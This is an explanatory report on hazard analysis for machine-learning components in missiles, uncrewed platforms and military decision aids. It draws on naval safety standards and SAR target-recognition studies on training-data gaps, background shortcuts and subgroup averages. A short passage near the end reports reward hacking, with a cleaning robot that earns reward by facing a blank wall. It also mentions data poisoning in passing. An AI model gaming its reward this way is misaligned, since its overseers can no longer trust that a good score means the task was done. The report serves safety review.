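# Identifying Hazards of Machine-Learning Components in Weapons, Autonomous Platforms and Military Decision Aids

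## Hazards, mishaps and learned components in weapons

Machine learning produces software by fitting it to examples or to a reward, instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Engineers can use a learned component to recognise targets in a missile, steer an uncrewed vehicle, or propose routes and targets to a commander in a planning program. Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could kill, injure or destroy by accident. Ordnance authorities have practised it for decades on explosives, fuzes and conventional software. Learned components make this harder because much of the practice depends on reading the rules a program follows, and a learned component has no written rules. In a 2019 study for the US Navy, the American research organisation CNA listed civilian casualties, fratricide (attacks on one's own side) and accidental escalation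 among the possible harms.

### Four terms and one missile

American weapon programmes take their safety vocabulary from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A missile designed to destroy ballistic missile launchers can illustrate the standard's main terms. A camera in the missile's nose feeds images to a learned component, the recogniser, which sorts the structures below into launchers and everything else. Nagy and Miller (2021) use nearly the same case in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, where an algorithm has to tell a launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower.

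A *mishap* is an unplanned event that kills or injures people, makes them ill through their work, or damages equipment, property or the environment. Here the mishap is that the missile hits the hospital. The definition depends on whether the harm was unintended, and nobody intended to kill patients. This targeting error is therefore a matter for ordnance safety, even though the missile flew and detonated as designed and the field's traditional subjects are magazine fires and premature explosions. The Department has since moved further in this direction. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a change of 27 September 2023 that added a definition of civilian harm to the standard, and added civilian-harm requirements to the examples of what a programme must identify at the outset. It lists no amendment to the definition of a mishap,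 so the link between civilian harm and mishaps still depends on reading the two definitions together.

A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. In the example, the hazard is that the missile is in flight and armed, the recogniser has output "launcher" for the hospital tower, and no other part of the system will stop the attack. This is a condition of the whole system, since the same wrong output on a test bench would endanger nobody.

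For that reason, a component's error rate is a poor measure of danger. The error rate alone does not determine how likely a recogniser is to pick out a hospital or church as the target, though Nagy and Miller put that likelihood at 10% for one that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the camera passes over 1,000 structures, ten of them launchers, and the recogniser is right about 90% of the time on both launchers and other structures. It flags about nine launchers and 99 other structures, so eleven in twelve of the structures it flags are not launchers. With the same recogniser, the chance of hitting a hospital may be far below 10% if the crew fires only into an area where other intelligence has placed a launcher and where no tower stands.

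A *causal factor* is a mechanism that triggers the hazard, and one hazard usually has several. The training images might contain no hospital towers seen from the missile's angle of approach. Ice on the camera window or a damaged file could lead to the same wrong output. Nagy and Miller describe a case of file damage in which a weapon already aboard ship receives new training data over a poor connection, and the crew wrongly believes the download was good. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, draws a chain in which causal factors in people, subsystems and interfaces produce a hazard, the hazard may lead to a mishap, and the mishap has an effect, such as a death or the loss of equipment.

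A *control measure* (the standard's own term is "mitigation measure") removes the hazard, or lowers the severity or the likelihood of the mishap. The Department of Defense ranks such measures in five steps of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Remove the hazard by choice of design. The designers could leave out the recogniser and send the missile to coordinates that people fixed before launch, at the price of a different hazard, a wrong coordinate.
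2. Alter the design to reduce the risk, for instance by letting the recogniser search only a small area.
3. Add an engineered feature. The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, which Hales quotes, mentions a pre-planned abort after launch, a way of rendering the weapon safe, and adjustable yield.
4. Add a warning device that alerts the crew while they can still act.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a rule that the crew check a map for hospitals.

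For mishaps in the two gravest severity categories, which cover any death, programmes should avoid using the last of these alone.

### How engineers make a learned component

Building the recogniser begins with collecting data, here images of launchers and of whatever else stands where the missile might fly. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in the Naval Postgraduate School technical report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list choices that this step involves: what information to gather, which sensor to use, how to define the categories, how to handle missing values, and how soon the data will go out of date. People then label each image "launcher" or "not launcher", which can introduce more errors. Nagy and Miller imagine a weapon that finds its turn points by radar. Someone has entered one turn point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of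 1,500 metres, so the ground there is about 3,400 feet higher than labelled, and the weapon will probably fly into it.

Next the engineers choose an objective, a formula that scores how far the component's outputs lie from the labels. Fitting is a search for a good score. The component is a mathematical function *f* with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a computer changes them little by little. With images x₁ … xₙ, labels y₁ … yₙ, parameters θ and a penalty *L* for each wrong answer, the computer looks for the θ that makes this average as small as it can:

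(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

The labelled images are the expression's only source of information about hospitals and launchers. Some components are trained with a reward instead of labels. The computer tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward.

The last step is to test the component on labelled images that the engineers held back from the fitting. This test catches underfitting, where the component does badly even on its training images, and overfitting, where it does well on those but badly on new ones. It will not catch problems caused by something missing from both the training and test images, which usually come from the same collection. It is sensible to assume that performance in real use will be lower than laboratory estimates. Kroll and Berzins write that it is necessarily lower, which is too strong, since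 engineers could build a test harder than real use.

### Written and implied specifications

Conventional software starts from a written specification, which may state the output for each input or the rules the program must follow to compute it. For example, anyone can read a requirement that a fuze stay safe until the missile has flown a set distance. Verification means comparing the program's behaviour with the specification, and validation means checking whether the specification captures what the users wanted.

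No document states which arrangements of pixels the missile's recogniser should identify as a launcher. The engineers chose the training data and objective, and the specification is only implicit in those choices. Kroll and Berzins ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" A reviewer who reads every line of the recogniser's code will find only correct arithmetic, which doesn't show whether it identifies launchers correctly. A tester can count disagreements with the labels, but the labels cover only a finite sample of the unlimited range of places where the missile might fly.

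Engineers can still write requirements for the system around the component, for example that the missile must never detonate outside a given area, and verify those without knowing what the recogniser has learned from its images. Kroll and Berzins discuss a related approach, in which engineers set bounds on the system's behaviour and then argue that anything inside them is safe. They add that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true. The same difficulty arises with expert systems, which combine facts and rules from human specialists. Someone declared each part of such a system, but nobody wrote down its behaviour as a whole. Although data-driven systems are harder to verify, Kroll and Berzins see one advantage in them. Analysts can question the data directly, whereas a rule-based system's assumptions about the world are often hidden in its rules.

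### Three settings

*Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, Barton and Kroll, 2021) summarises a Naval Postgraduate School project that identified safety concerns in three settings: weapon systems; autonomous systems that carry weapons, sensors or communications equipment; and mission planning and decision aids. The settings differ in what the learned component outputs and in what must then go wrong before anyone is hurt.

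Inside a weapon, a learned component may help with navigation, avoiding terrain or other craft, and recognising the target. A recogniser typically outputs a category, a confidence score and a position in the image, and the guidance software can act on these immediately. Kroll and Berzins point out that a component limited to a fixed set of categories will assign an unforeseen kind of object to one of them, unless its designers built in a working "none of the above" option. There are few safeguards to prevent a wrong output from causing harm. There may be a limit on the search area, an abort command if the missile has a link to receive one, and the fuze. A fuze that arms on timing or mechanical forces protects the crew that launched the weapon, but its arming does not depend on what the recogniser has picked.

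An autonomous platform carries a weapon or sensor and is meant to return. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines an unmanned system as one that has no operator aboard and is designed to return or be recoverable, which excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. The system includes the control station as well as the vehicle. Learned components on a platform can output steering commands, routes, and detections and tracks of objects, so they may cause harm through a collision as well as a shot. The guide gives the example of a platform that delivers a weapon to a target that is no longer hostile, where a human might have noticed the change and held fire. The operator at the control station is the main barrier against such harm, but the Department foresaw in 2007 that people might give up control altogether.

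On a platform that only carries sensors, a false detection injures nobody until someone acts on it. Green describes one such platform, the Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, a mobile set of cameras whose software detects people and vehicles and tracks them from frame to frame.

A mission planner or decision aid outputs advice, such as a ranking of targets, a route, a forecast of whether an aircraft will survive or, in Green's example, a recommendation on whether to engage. A person formally decides, but that does not necessarily make this the safest setting, with the platform more dangerous and the seeker the most dangerous. Kroll and Berzins call it a gross oversimplification to suppose that a human in the chain means tighter control. They note that people take part in every such system, if only by building it and setting its goal, and argue that control depends on whether those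 people will notice that the system has failed and can override it before the failure has real effects. A missile crew with a clear picture and a working abort command may therefore be a stronger barrier than a commander with ten seconds to decide and no other source of information.

### Who reviews weapon safety

Armed forces assign these judgements to reviewers outside the team that builds the weapon. In the US Navy, the reviewing authority is the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which describes itself as the Navy's technical authority for weapon system safety. Its parent command, the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), stresses NOSSA's independence. NAVSEA's *DON Explosives Safety* lists the review bodies as the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and three technical panels, including one for software and one for fuzes. A 2005 NOSSA briefing listed NOSSA as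 the board's chair and secretariat, with members from organisations including the fleet, the Naval Safety Center, the naval aviation command and the Marine Corps.

NOSSA's engineers follow MIL-STD-882E. They analyse what could go wrong with each function of a weapon and how bad it would be. The standard grades software partly by how much control it has over a dangerous function (its software control category). Berzins and colleagues write that NOSSA makes the risk decisions on naval employment. Under the standard, however, an authority named in a separate Department instruction must formally accept a risk before anyone exposes people to the known hazard. The standard also refers to AOP-52, NATO's guidance on software in munitions.

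The standard dates from 2012 and, as Green noted in 2023, contained no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force drafted a successor in January 2021, with a covering letter describing the existing guidance on these topics as "woefully lacking". DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and as of October 2024 the successor still awaited approval. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, mention that NOSSA was already looking into policy and guidelines specific to learned functions.

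The 2021 project at the Naval Postgraduate School was part of the same effort. Its sponsor was a naval weapons laboratory, and its purpose was to help people who must judge how likely unwanted events are. Berzins and colleagues named seven concerns that go beyond whether the algorithms are correct:

1. whether the training data is adequate;
2. whether the training objective is valid, that is, whether a good score means good behaviour;
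3. whether anyone understands the requirements that the data implies;
4. whether the people who work with the component keep an accurate picture of the situation;
5. whether procedures exist for recognising failures and recovering from them;
6. how the component's behaviour interacts with the doctrine, procedures and constraints of the organisation around it;
7. how well that behaviour can adapt when the doctrine, procedures and constraints change.

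The list came from a literature search and a research seminar of students and faculty, with student case studies of possible remedies. It is a considered expert judgement, not derived from accidents with learned components in weapons. It has no entry for an adversary who crafts inputs to fool the component, although the same summary reports that no published defence against such inputs was viable. Another finding, on automatic systems that hand control back to an unprepared human, supports the fourth and fifth concerns. Overall, the project concluded that the state of the art in assessing such systems did not meet the Navy's needs.

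### Is inadequate training data a hazard?

Strictly, none of the seven concerns is a hazard. Most are causal factors, and the one about recovery procedures is a missing control measure. Berzins and colleagues call them "concerns" when they list them, but also say that the project "identified hazards associated with AI systems", and Kroll and Berzins discuss bias, data poisoning and privacy under the heading of hazard analysis. Green puts faults in the training data under "Causal Factors", and Nagy and Miller call them root causes. Green's list and Nagy and Miller's both come from work by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

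The standard's wording alone does not settle whether a training set with no hospitals in it is a hazard or a causal factor. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and the Department of Defense includes data in its definition of a system, so the training set could count as a hazard. The better reasons for calling it a causal factor are practical.

Analysts rate a hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap it could lead to, and a gap in a data set has no severity of its own. In the missile, the missing images could lead to the deaths of a ward full of people. In a program that counts buildings for a map, the same gap might do no harm. Nagy and Miller multiply 31 root causes by at least 15 weapon functions to get 465 or more combinations to assess (their table shows 13 functions, which would make 403). Analysts cannot rate even a combination as specific as "mislabelled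 data in navigation" until someone works out where the weapon would land.

The choice of word also affects which remedies people look for. If the entry in the hazard list reads "inadequate training data", the obvious remedy is more data, and the programme may close the entry once a reviewer approves the new images, even though ice on the camera window or a corrupted file could still send the missile into the hospital. An entry that names the hazard has to stay open until the programme has dealt with every known cause. It also makes people more likely to consider controls such as the abort command, which can work whatever made the recogniser err. More data could hardly justify closing the entry as "eliminated", because the Department reserves that word for mishaps that can no longer occur, and Kroll and Berzins observe that no practical data set covers everything that can happen in a physical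 environment.

Under strict usage, a data fault listed in the "causes" column of someone else's form may end up with no owner, and the data scientists who could repair it may never see the form. Green mentions proposals from 2023 for separate hazard assessments of data sets, which would involve the data science team early. A programme can keep the strict usage and also assess data sets separately, as long as its data record lists the hazards each fault could trigger. For example, a single wrong elevation may appear in both the missile's navigation and the route planner that sends an aircraft over the same hill.

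## Training data that does not match the conditions of use

Many errors that a learned component makes in the field result from choices people made months earlier, such as where to fly the camera, in what weather, and who would label the pictures. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists data faults that can spoil software's advice on whether to fire. A data set may leave out whole scenarios, or only the unusual ones. It may be biased, corrupted or wrongly labelled, and the programme may have no criterion for how much data is enough. Someone may also have planted bad data, which is a security problem as well as a safety one.

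### Missing conditions and rare events

Kroll and Berzins imagine a targeting system that engineers test on land in a temperate climate but a force uses at sea in the tropics or near a desert. Dust clouds could be rare in the tests but common in use. Suppose the recogniser in the missile example was trained on images without dust. A dust cloud blurs the rows of windows that distinguish hospital towers from upright launchers in those images, and the recogniser outputs "launcher" for a tower. If the missile is also armed and nobody can abort the attack, all the conditions for the hazard are met.

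Research on radar images illustrates how large such effects can be. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received by a moving aircraft into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of such images, taken from a drone, of 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. An image-recognition network called ConvNeXt, trained on images from one radar frequency band, named 88.4% of the vehicles correctly in images from another band. When its training images covered only a 60° range of directions around the vehicle, it named 21.1% correctly from the remaining directions, where guessing would give 2.5%. Whether a difference has a fairly mild or a crippling effect has to be measured.

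In the preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used the same images to study the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar points. He trained networks at some angles and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data constant. Accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the training angles, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. If a seeker behaved similarly, it could lose much of its accuracy when a planner chose a steeper dive to get past air defences, even with no change to its software.

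The gaps in a data set are rarely random. The drone flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, and the labellers could not mark some vehicles because they were too obscured. Both the training set and the test therefore lacked the hardest images. Kroll and Berzins describe a similar problem in wartime, when statisticians mapped the holes in British bombers that had returned from missions. They realised that the armour belonged where they found the fewest holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. A military collection of launcher images may have a similar bias, since it comes from launchers that somebody managed to find, and a recogniser trained on it may have had no examples of well-hidden ones.

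Some conditions are missing from training data because they rarely occur. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a surveillance system that looks for periscopes. Its operators can record unlimited images of empty ocean, but they cannot in practice obtain many varied images of real enemy periscopes. Suppose 20 images in 100,000 contain one. Training minimises the average penalty over all the images, so it can produce a component that always outputs "empty sea", which is correct for 99.98% of them. The hazard is then that a ship holds its course towards a submarine while its crew believe the system would detect a periscope.

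Engineers can raise the penalty for a missed periscope or train the component on the 20 images more often. Either change stops the component from ignoring periscopes but adds no variety to the training data. If all 20 images showed calm water, the data would still contain no example of a periscope among whitecaps.

### Wrong labels and synthetic images

Labels are hard to get right even under good conditions. Liu and colleagues could work from records of which vehicle stood where because their project had placed the vehicles, whereas nobody has such records for an enemy's launchers. Fourteen labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the images, and the researchers still mention noisy labels and misplaced boxes. Researchers can label ships using data from the vessels' tracking systems, but noise remains a serious problem there too.

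Scattered labelling mistakes usually do limited harm because correct labels outnumber them, but consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the labellers mark every long, covered lorry as a launcher, the recogniser learns to do the same. If they also labelled the test images, these errors count as correct answers, so the test score stays high even though the missile is prone to turn towards a grain lorry on a public road. A second team with the same overhead images and instructions would probably repeat the mistake. It could catch the mistake only if it had other evidence, such as photographs from the ground.

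Where real images are lacking, engineers can simulate them. Liu and colleagues report that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in the terrain, in how the target scatters the signal, and in speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images. Researchers usually imitate an obstruction by setting part of the image to zero, but a real tree adds its own echoes, and a real building may cast a radar shadow across the target.

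Such differences can cause wrong outputs in at least two ways. If only the launchers in the training set are synthetic, the component can score well by telling synthetic images from real ones, and it will miss real launchers. If the hospitals are the synthetic images instead, it may learn to reject hospitals only when they look as clean as simulated ones. Adding more effects to the simulator helps the component handle those effects. However, Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that a model trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that kind but gains nothing on other kinds. If so, training with simulated rain on the lens would not prepare a seeker for dirt.

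### Background clues learned in place of the target

A component can also learn a pattern that holds across its training images but not elsewhere. The usual example, which Kroll and Berzins call likely apocryphal, is an early program that supposedly told Soviet tanks from others by the lighting in the photographs. Radar research offers real evidence of the same fault.

Most of it concerns MSTAR, a set of radar images that two American defence research agencies released in the 1990s. The images show ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Good networks score about 99%. But most of the public images come from a single location, and the terrain around each type of vehicle looks much the same in the training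 and test images.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Its accuracy was 98% with nothing hidden, 33% with the terrain hidden and 27% with the vehicle hidden, so hiding the terrain reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. With the vehicle hidden, the network still identified 97% of the ZIL trucks and 88% of the BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, but none of the T-72 tanks. The figure for the trucks may be misleading, because the network may simply output "ZIL" when an image contains little information. The training images also had no black patches, so part of the fall in accuracy may be due to the patches being unfamiliar.

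Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each region contributes to the network's score for the correct vehicle. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the terrain T, the vehicle V and the vehicle's radar shadow S. Let *v* be the score when only the regions in brackets are visible, with noise in place of the others. The contribution of the terrain is

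⅓[v(T) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(T,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(T,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,V,S) − v(V,S)]

The terrain's contribution is what it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear. In eight networks with test accuracies between 93% and 98%, the terrain's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and the most accurate network had the highest share. Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to terrain brightness differs by vehicle type in the same way in the training and test images. When they randomised that ratio, the terrain's share fell, though the larger networks continued to use the terrain's texture.

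Shaya avoided the problem of unfamiliar black patches by training and testing networks on images masked in the same way. He extended the experiment to the newer ATRNet-STAR images, using both a random split and a test on kinds of terrain absent from training.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
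| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new terrain | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR result with the vehicle removed comes from images in which only a frame 16 pixels wide remained. The size of the mask matters because Belloni and colleagues had suggested that the terrain might be useful for an innocent reason, namely that radar signals bouncing between the vehicle and the ground can leave traces of the vehicle's shape beside it. Shaya found almost the same accuracy with a smaller mask (74.9%), so the useful information is not confined to the ground next to the vehicle, although some of the vehicle's shadow may reach into the frame. His experiment measures how much information the terrain holds, whereas the two earlier studies measure how much a network trained on whole images uses it.

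By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied three tools that estimate which parts of an image influenced an output, and reported that a network trained on MSTAR relied only on the target. Networks may well differ in this respect, as the spread from 27% to 50% suggests. The finding cannot show that terrain is useless as a clue in MSTAR, because networks that were never shown a vehicle scored over 70%.

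Shaya's network was 96.8% accurate on held-out images of the training terrain, but on new terrain its accuracy on whole images fell by 74 points. The background contributed to the errors, but removing it recovered only eight points, so most of the loss needs another explanation. Trees and buildings in the new scenes partly hide the vehicles and change their echoes, which may account for some of it. The "vehicle only" images also kept a margin of ground around the vehicle, so some background remained.

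A larger and more specialised model did not remove the fault. When the vehicle was removed from the images, SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt. The two scored nearly the same on whole images, so comparing only their standard scores would not have shown this difference.

The same fault could arise in the missile if its training images showed launchers that intelligence aircraft had photographed on concrete pads. The recogniser would learn to treat concrete in open ground as a sign of a launcher. The missile would then be likely to target a hospital with a helicopter pad and to miss a launcher parked under trees. Shaya's controls can expose this kind of misleading clue before anyone fields the weapon, but they require two extra training runs.

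### How an average hides a failing subgroup

Kroll and Berzins describe a system that identifies aircraft parts and sees mostly parts from fixed-wing aircraft and only a few from helicopters. A version with whole aircraft makes the arithmetic plain. A test set has 10,000 images, of which 9,500 show fixed-wing aircraft and 500 show helicopters. The component is right on 99% of the fixed-wing images and 40% of the helicopters:

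(9,500 × 0.99 + 500 × 0.40) / 10,000 = (9,405 + 200) / 10,000 = 96.05%

A programme office that sees only this figure would probably be pleased with it. If the component misclassified every helicopter, the score would still be 94.05%. In an air-defence system, the 300 errors could be friendly medical helicopters that the display shows as attack drones.

The average also depends on the mix of images. In an area where half the aircraft are helicopters, the same component would be right 69.5% of the time. The mix can also reverse a comparison between products. Suppose a rival component is better on both groups, scoring 99.5% on fixed-wing aircraft and 50% on helicopters, but its makers tested it on equal numbers of each. Its overall score would be 74.75%, and a buyer who compared only the overall scores would choose the worse component. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Kroll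 and Berzins cite a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men overall, although each department admitted women at a higher rate than men.

The remedy is to report results separately for each subgroup, but someone has to define the subgroups. This is true even with clustering, which data scientists often hope can do the job. A clustering algorithm groups similar images without using labels, but someone must define "similar" and decide how fine the groups should be. Kroll and Berzins point out that no natural way of clustering exists for data in general. Grouping by brightness may separate day from night, and grouping by background may separate sea from land. The helicopters could be scattered across all four groups, and the average result for each group would then look acceptable.

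Only people who know the mission can say which distinctions matter. A pilot knows that medical helicopters fly low near the front. A lawyer or targeting officer knows that a hospital differs from an office block of the same shape in ways that pixel measurements do not capture. Clustering can suggest groups for these people to examine, but good performance on every automatically generated cluster is weak evidence that the component performs well on every subgroup.

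Splitting the results into smaller groups makes the accuracy estimates less precise. With 500 helicopters, an observed accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. With ten helicopters, four correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The test may include no helicopters at night over snow, in which case the report should show "not tested" instead of a percentage.

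Jatho and Kroll apply the point to a hypothetical gunner whose target-recognition system is right 98% of the time, while a trained soldier is right 88% of the time on the same test. They ask whether the gunner can trust the system's better average to mean better performance in the situation at hand. The gunner cannot tell without test results for that kind of situation.

### Why held-out test scores are optimistic

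Even a score for the right subgroup is usually too high if the test images come from the same collection as the training images. The main ATRNet-STAR test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, as Shaya notes, so a random split tends to put close copies in both sets. MSTAR's standard test has a related weakness because, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), its vehicles mainly share their serial numbers and configurations with those in the training set. A missile would be used against other vehicles of the same type, with different equipment strapped to them.

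In tests by Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt scored 96.0% on the random split and 16.5% on new terrain. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the terrain, because the model tested on new terrain was also trained on fewer than a third as many images. Shaya's comparison is fairer because the same trained networks produced both scores, 96.8% on held-out images of familiar terrain and 22.8% on new terrain. A programme that tested only on familiar terrain would have had no warning of this drop.

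Test scores can also be too optimistic because developers use them to choose among designs, and the chosen designs tend to suit that particular test. Jatho and Kroll cite research in which image-recognition models lost accuracy on new test images from the same source as the old ones, while people did not. Some teams use cross-validation, rotating which part of the data they hold out, but every part still comes from the same places, days and sensors. Kroll and Berzins write that even this procedure gives only an optimistic estimate of the error.

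Kroll and Berzins also describe programs that predict sepsis in intensive-care patients. Doctors welcomed them at first, but a program that worked in one hospital did less well in another, and some became less useful in the same hospital over time. Hospitals can discover the problem because they see patients every day, but a weapon may spend years in storage before anyone learns how it performs against real targets.

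### Questions for the owners of the data

The faults above suggest questions that an analyst can put to the people who assembled the data.

- Who collected each part of the data, with which sensor, where and when, and for what original purpose?
- Who labelled it, and what evidence did they have besides the image itself?
- Which images did the team discard or fail to label, and why?
- What are the operating conditions, and how many images does the set contain for each important combination of place, weather, angle and target?
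- For conditions without images, how far away is the nearest condition that has some?
- Which subgroups did the team report separately, who chose them, and how large was each?
- By what criterion did the team decide that it had enough data?
- Has anyone outside the team relabelled a sample, and how often did they disagree?
- Do the test images show different vehicles, places and days from the training images, and who kept them from the developers?
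- How does the component score with the target removed, and with only the target visible?
- Which images are synthetic, and does any one category consist mainly of them?
- Has anyone compared synthetic and real images of the same object from the same angle, and does training on the synthetic ones raise accuracy on real ones?

Developers have to define the operating conditions before anyone can judge whether the training data covers them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a British method from the University of York for civil and other uses, requires an explicit description of the operating environment before anyone assigns safety requirements to a learned component. Requirements for the data come later, followed by separate steps for producing and validating it. One of its examples is a cancer-screening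 program that may perform differently with different X-ray machines, so its developers must define which machines and settings are allowed. For a seeker, the equivalent would be a list of approved cameras, altitudes and approach angles.

"We don't know" is a useful answer to any of these questions, because the analyst then knows where to assume the worst or restrict use. A data set with a well-documented gap may be safer to rely on than a larger one of unknown origin.

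### Would more data or better simulation solve the problem?

Collecting more images and building better simulators is largely the right cure for known gaps. If the recogniser fails in dust, dusty images will probably help, and relabelling will correct the mislabelled lorries. Liu and colleagues found that, on one of their tests, each doubling of the number of training images raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. But the test conditions were similar to those in training, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy in new conditions.

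Extra images help less if they do not cover the missing conditions. In Shaya's experiments with a fixed amount of data, spreading the images over more angles did not improve accuracy at an angle that was still missing. He did not test whether it would help with much more data at every angle. Filling only part of a gap can also reduce accuracy on what is still missing. In one experiment, networks trained on images taken at 15° and 60°, but ten of the 40 vehicle types had no images at 60°. When tested at 60°, the networks identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. They assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten to one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. The networks seem to have learned to associate the look of a 60° image with the types they had seen at that angle. Shaya calls these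 errors confident, but he counted the assignments and did not measure confidence. If the same thing happened in a weapon, adding steep-angle images of every launcher but not of buses could raise the chance of hitting a bus.

Simulation is good at finding failures. Engineers can place a periscope in any sea and any light, and if the component misses it in an easy scene, they have found a failure without needing a real submarine. A success is weaker evidence, because real scenes may differ in ways the simulator leaves out. Kroll and Berzins argue that nothing can ensure that simulated examples have even roughly the same distribution as examples from future conflicts, which are the ones that matter.

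The objection is easier to assess if accuracy in the field is written as a sum over conditions:

A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

Here *a₁* is the component's accuracy in condition 1, such as helicopters in daylight, and *p₁* is the share of real encounters that fall under that condition. More data can improve the *a* terms, and tests on real images can estimate them, as can simulation to the extent that the simulator is faithful. The *p* terms depend on how a future war is fought, which the enemy will partly choose. For example, an enemy who learns that the component recognises helicopters poorly has a reason to send more of them.

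A programme can avoid part of this problem by setting its accuracy requirement for the worst condition rather than for the average. If the component's true accuracy is at least 95% in every listed condition, it is at least 95% in any mixture of them, however the enemy changes the proportions. This does not cover conditions that nobody listed. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a new enemy vehicle, which a recogniser may not even identify as new.

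Conventional weapons are also used in wars they were not tested in, but a stricter standard for recognisers is fair because engineers know less about how a recogniser works. A fuze that arms under acceleration is subject to the same physics in a new country, so engineers can infer much about its behaviour there from tests on a range. Until someone checks, nobody knows whether a recogniser is responding to the launcher or to the concrete beneath it, and a test in which the two always appear together cannot show which.

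The unlisted conditions therefore require controls outside the data. Shaya proposes a simple one for radar systems. The angle from which the radar took an image is normally available, so the software can compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. The check does not require a better network, and it works even if the network's output shows no sign of trouble. However, it covers only what the system can measure about its own situation, such as the angle gap, and the system cannot easily measure whether a vehicle is of a new kind.

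## Training objectives that differ from the mission's aims

A component trained on excellent data can still be dangerous if the formula that scored it during training favoured the wrong behaviour. Green includes a model "optimized to the wrong cost function" in his list of causal factors. Berzins and colleagues left several research questions open in 2021, including how to detect and repair such faults.

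### Perfect scores for the wrong behaviour

Engineers call the average penalty that training reduces the *loss*. When training uses a *reward* instead, the total that it tries to increase is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here *r₁* is the reward after the first action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the missile's recogniser separates launchers from everything else without error, so its loss is as low as possible. The mission is to destroy working enemy launchers that the crew can lawfully attack. The recogniser correctly labels a burnt-out launcher, a captured one in friendly hands and one parked against a hospital wall as "launcher", so the missile might attack any of them.

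Rewards can fail in the same way. Green uses the example of an office-cleaning robot that might earn its reward without cleaning, which engineers call reward hacking. If the robot earns a point for every minute its camera shows no mess, it can earn the maximum by facing a blank wall.

### The engagement threshold

In a weapon, the relative costs of different errors matter as much as the number of errors. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a valid target, and assume for now that the recogniser estimates it accurately. Let C_wrong be the cost of attacking something that is not a valid target, and C_missed the cost of letting a valid target go. Correct decisions cost nothing. The average costs of the two choices are

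engage: (1 − p) × C_wrong

hold fire: p × C_missed

Engaging costs less on average when (1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_missed. Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_missed), and therefore

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrong engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for attacking is 0.99. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. With the same recogniser, the missile would attack a tower with *p* = 0.7 at a threshold of 0.5 but hold fire at 0.99. If the estimates are accurate, three in ten objects with *p* = 0.7 are not valid targets.

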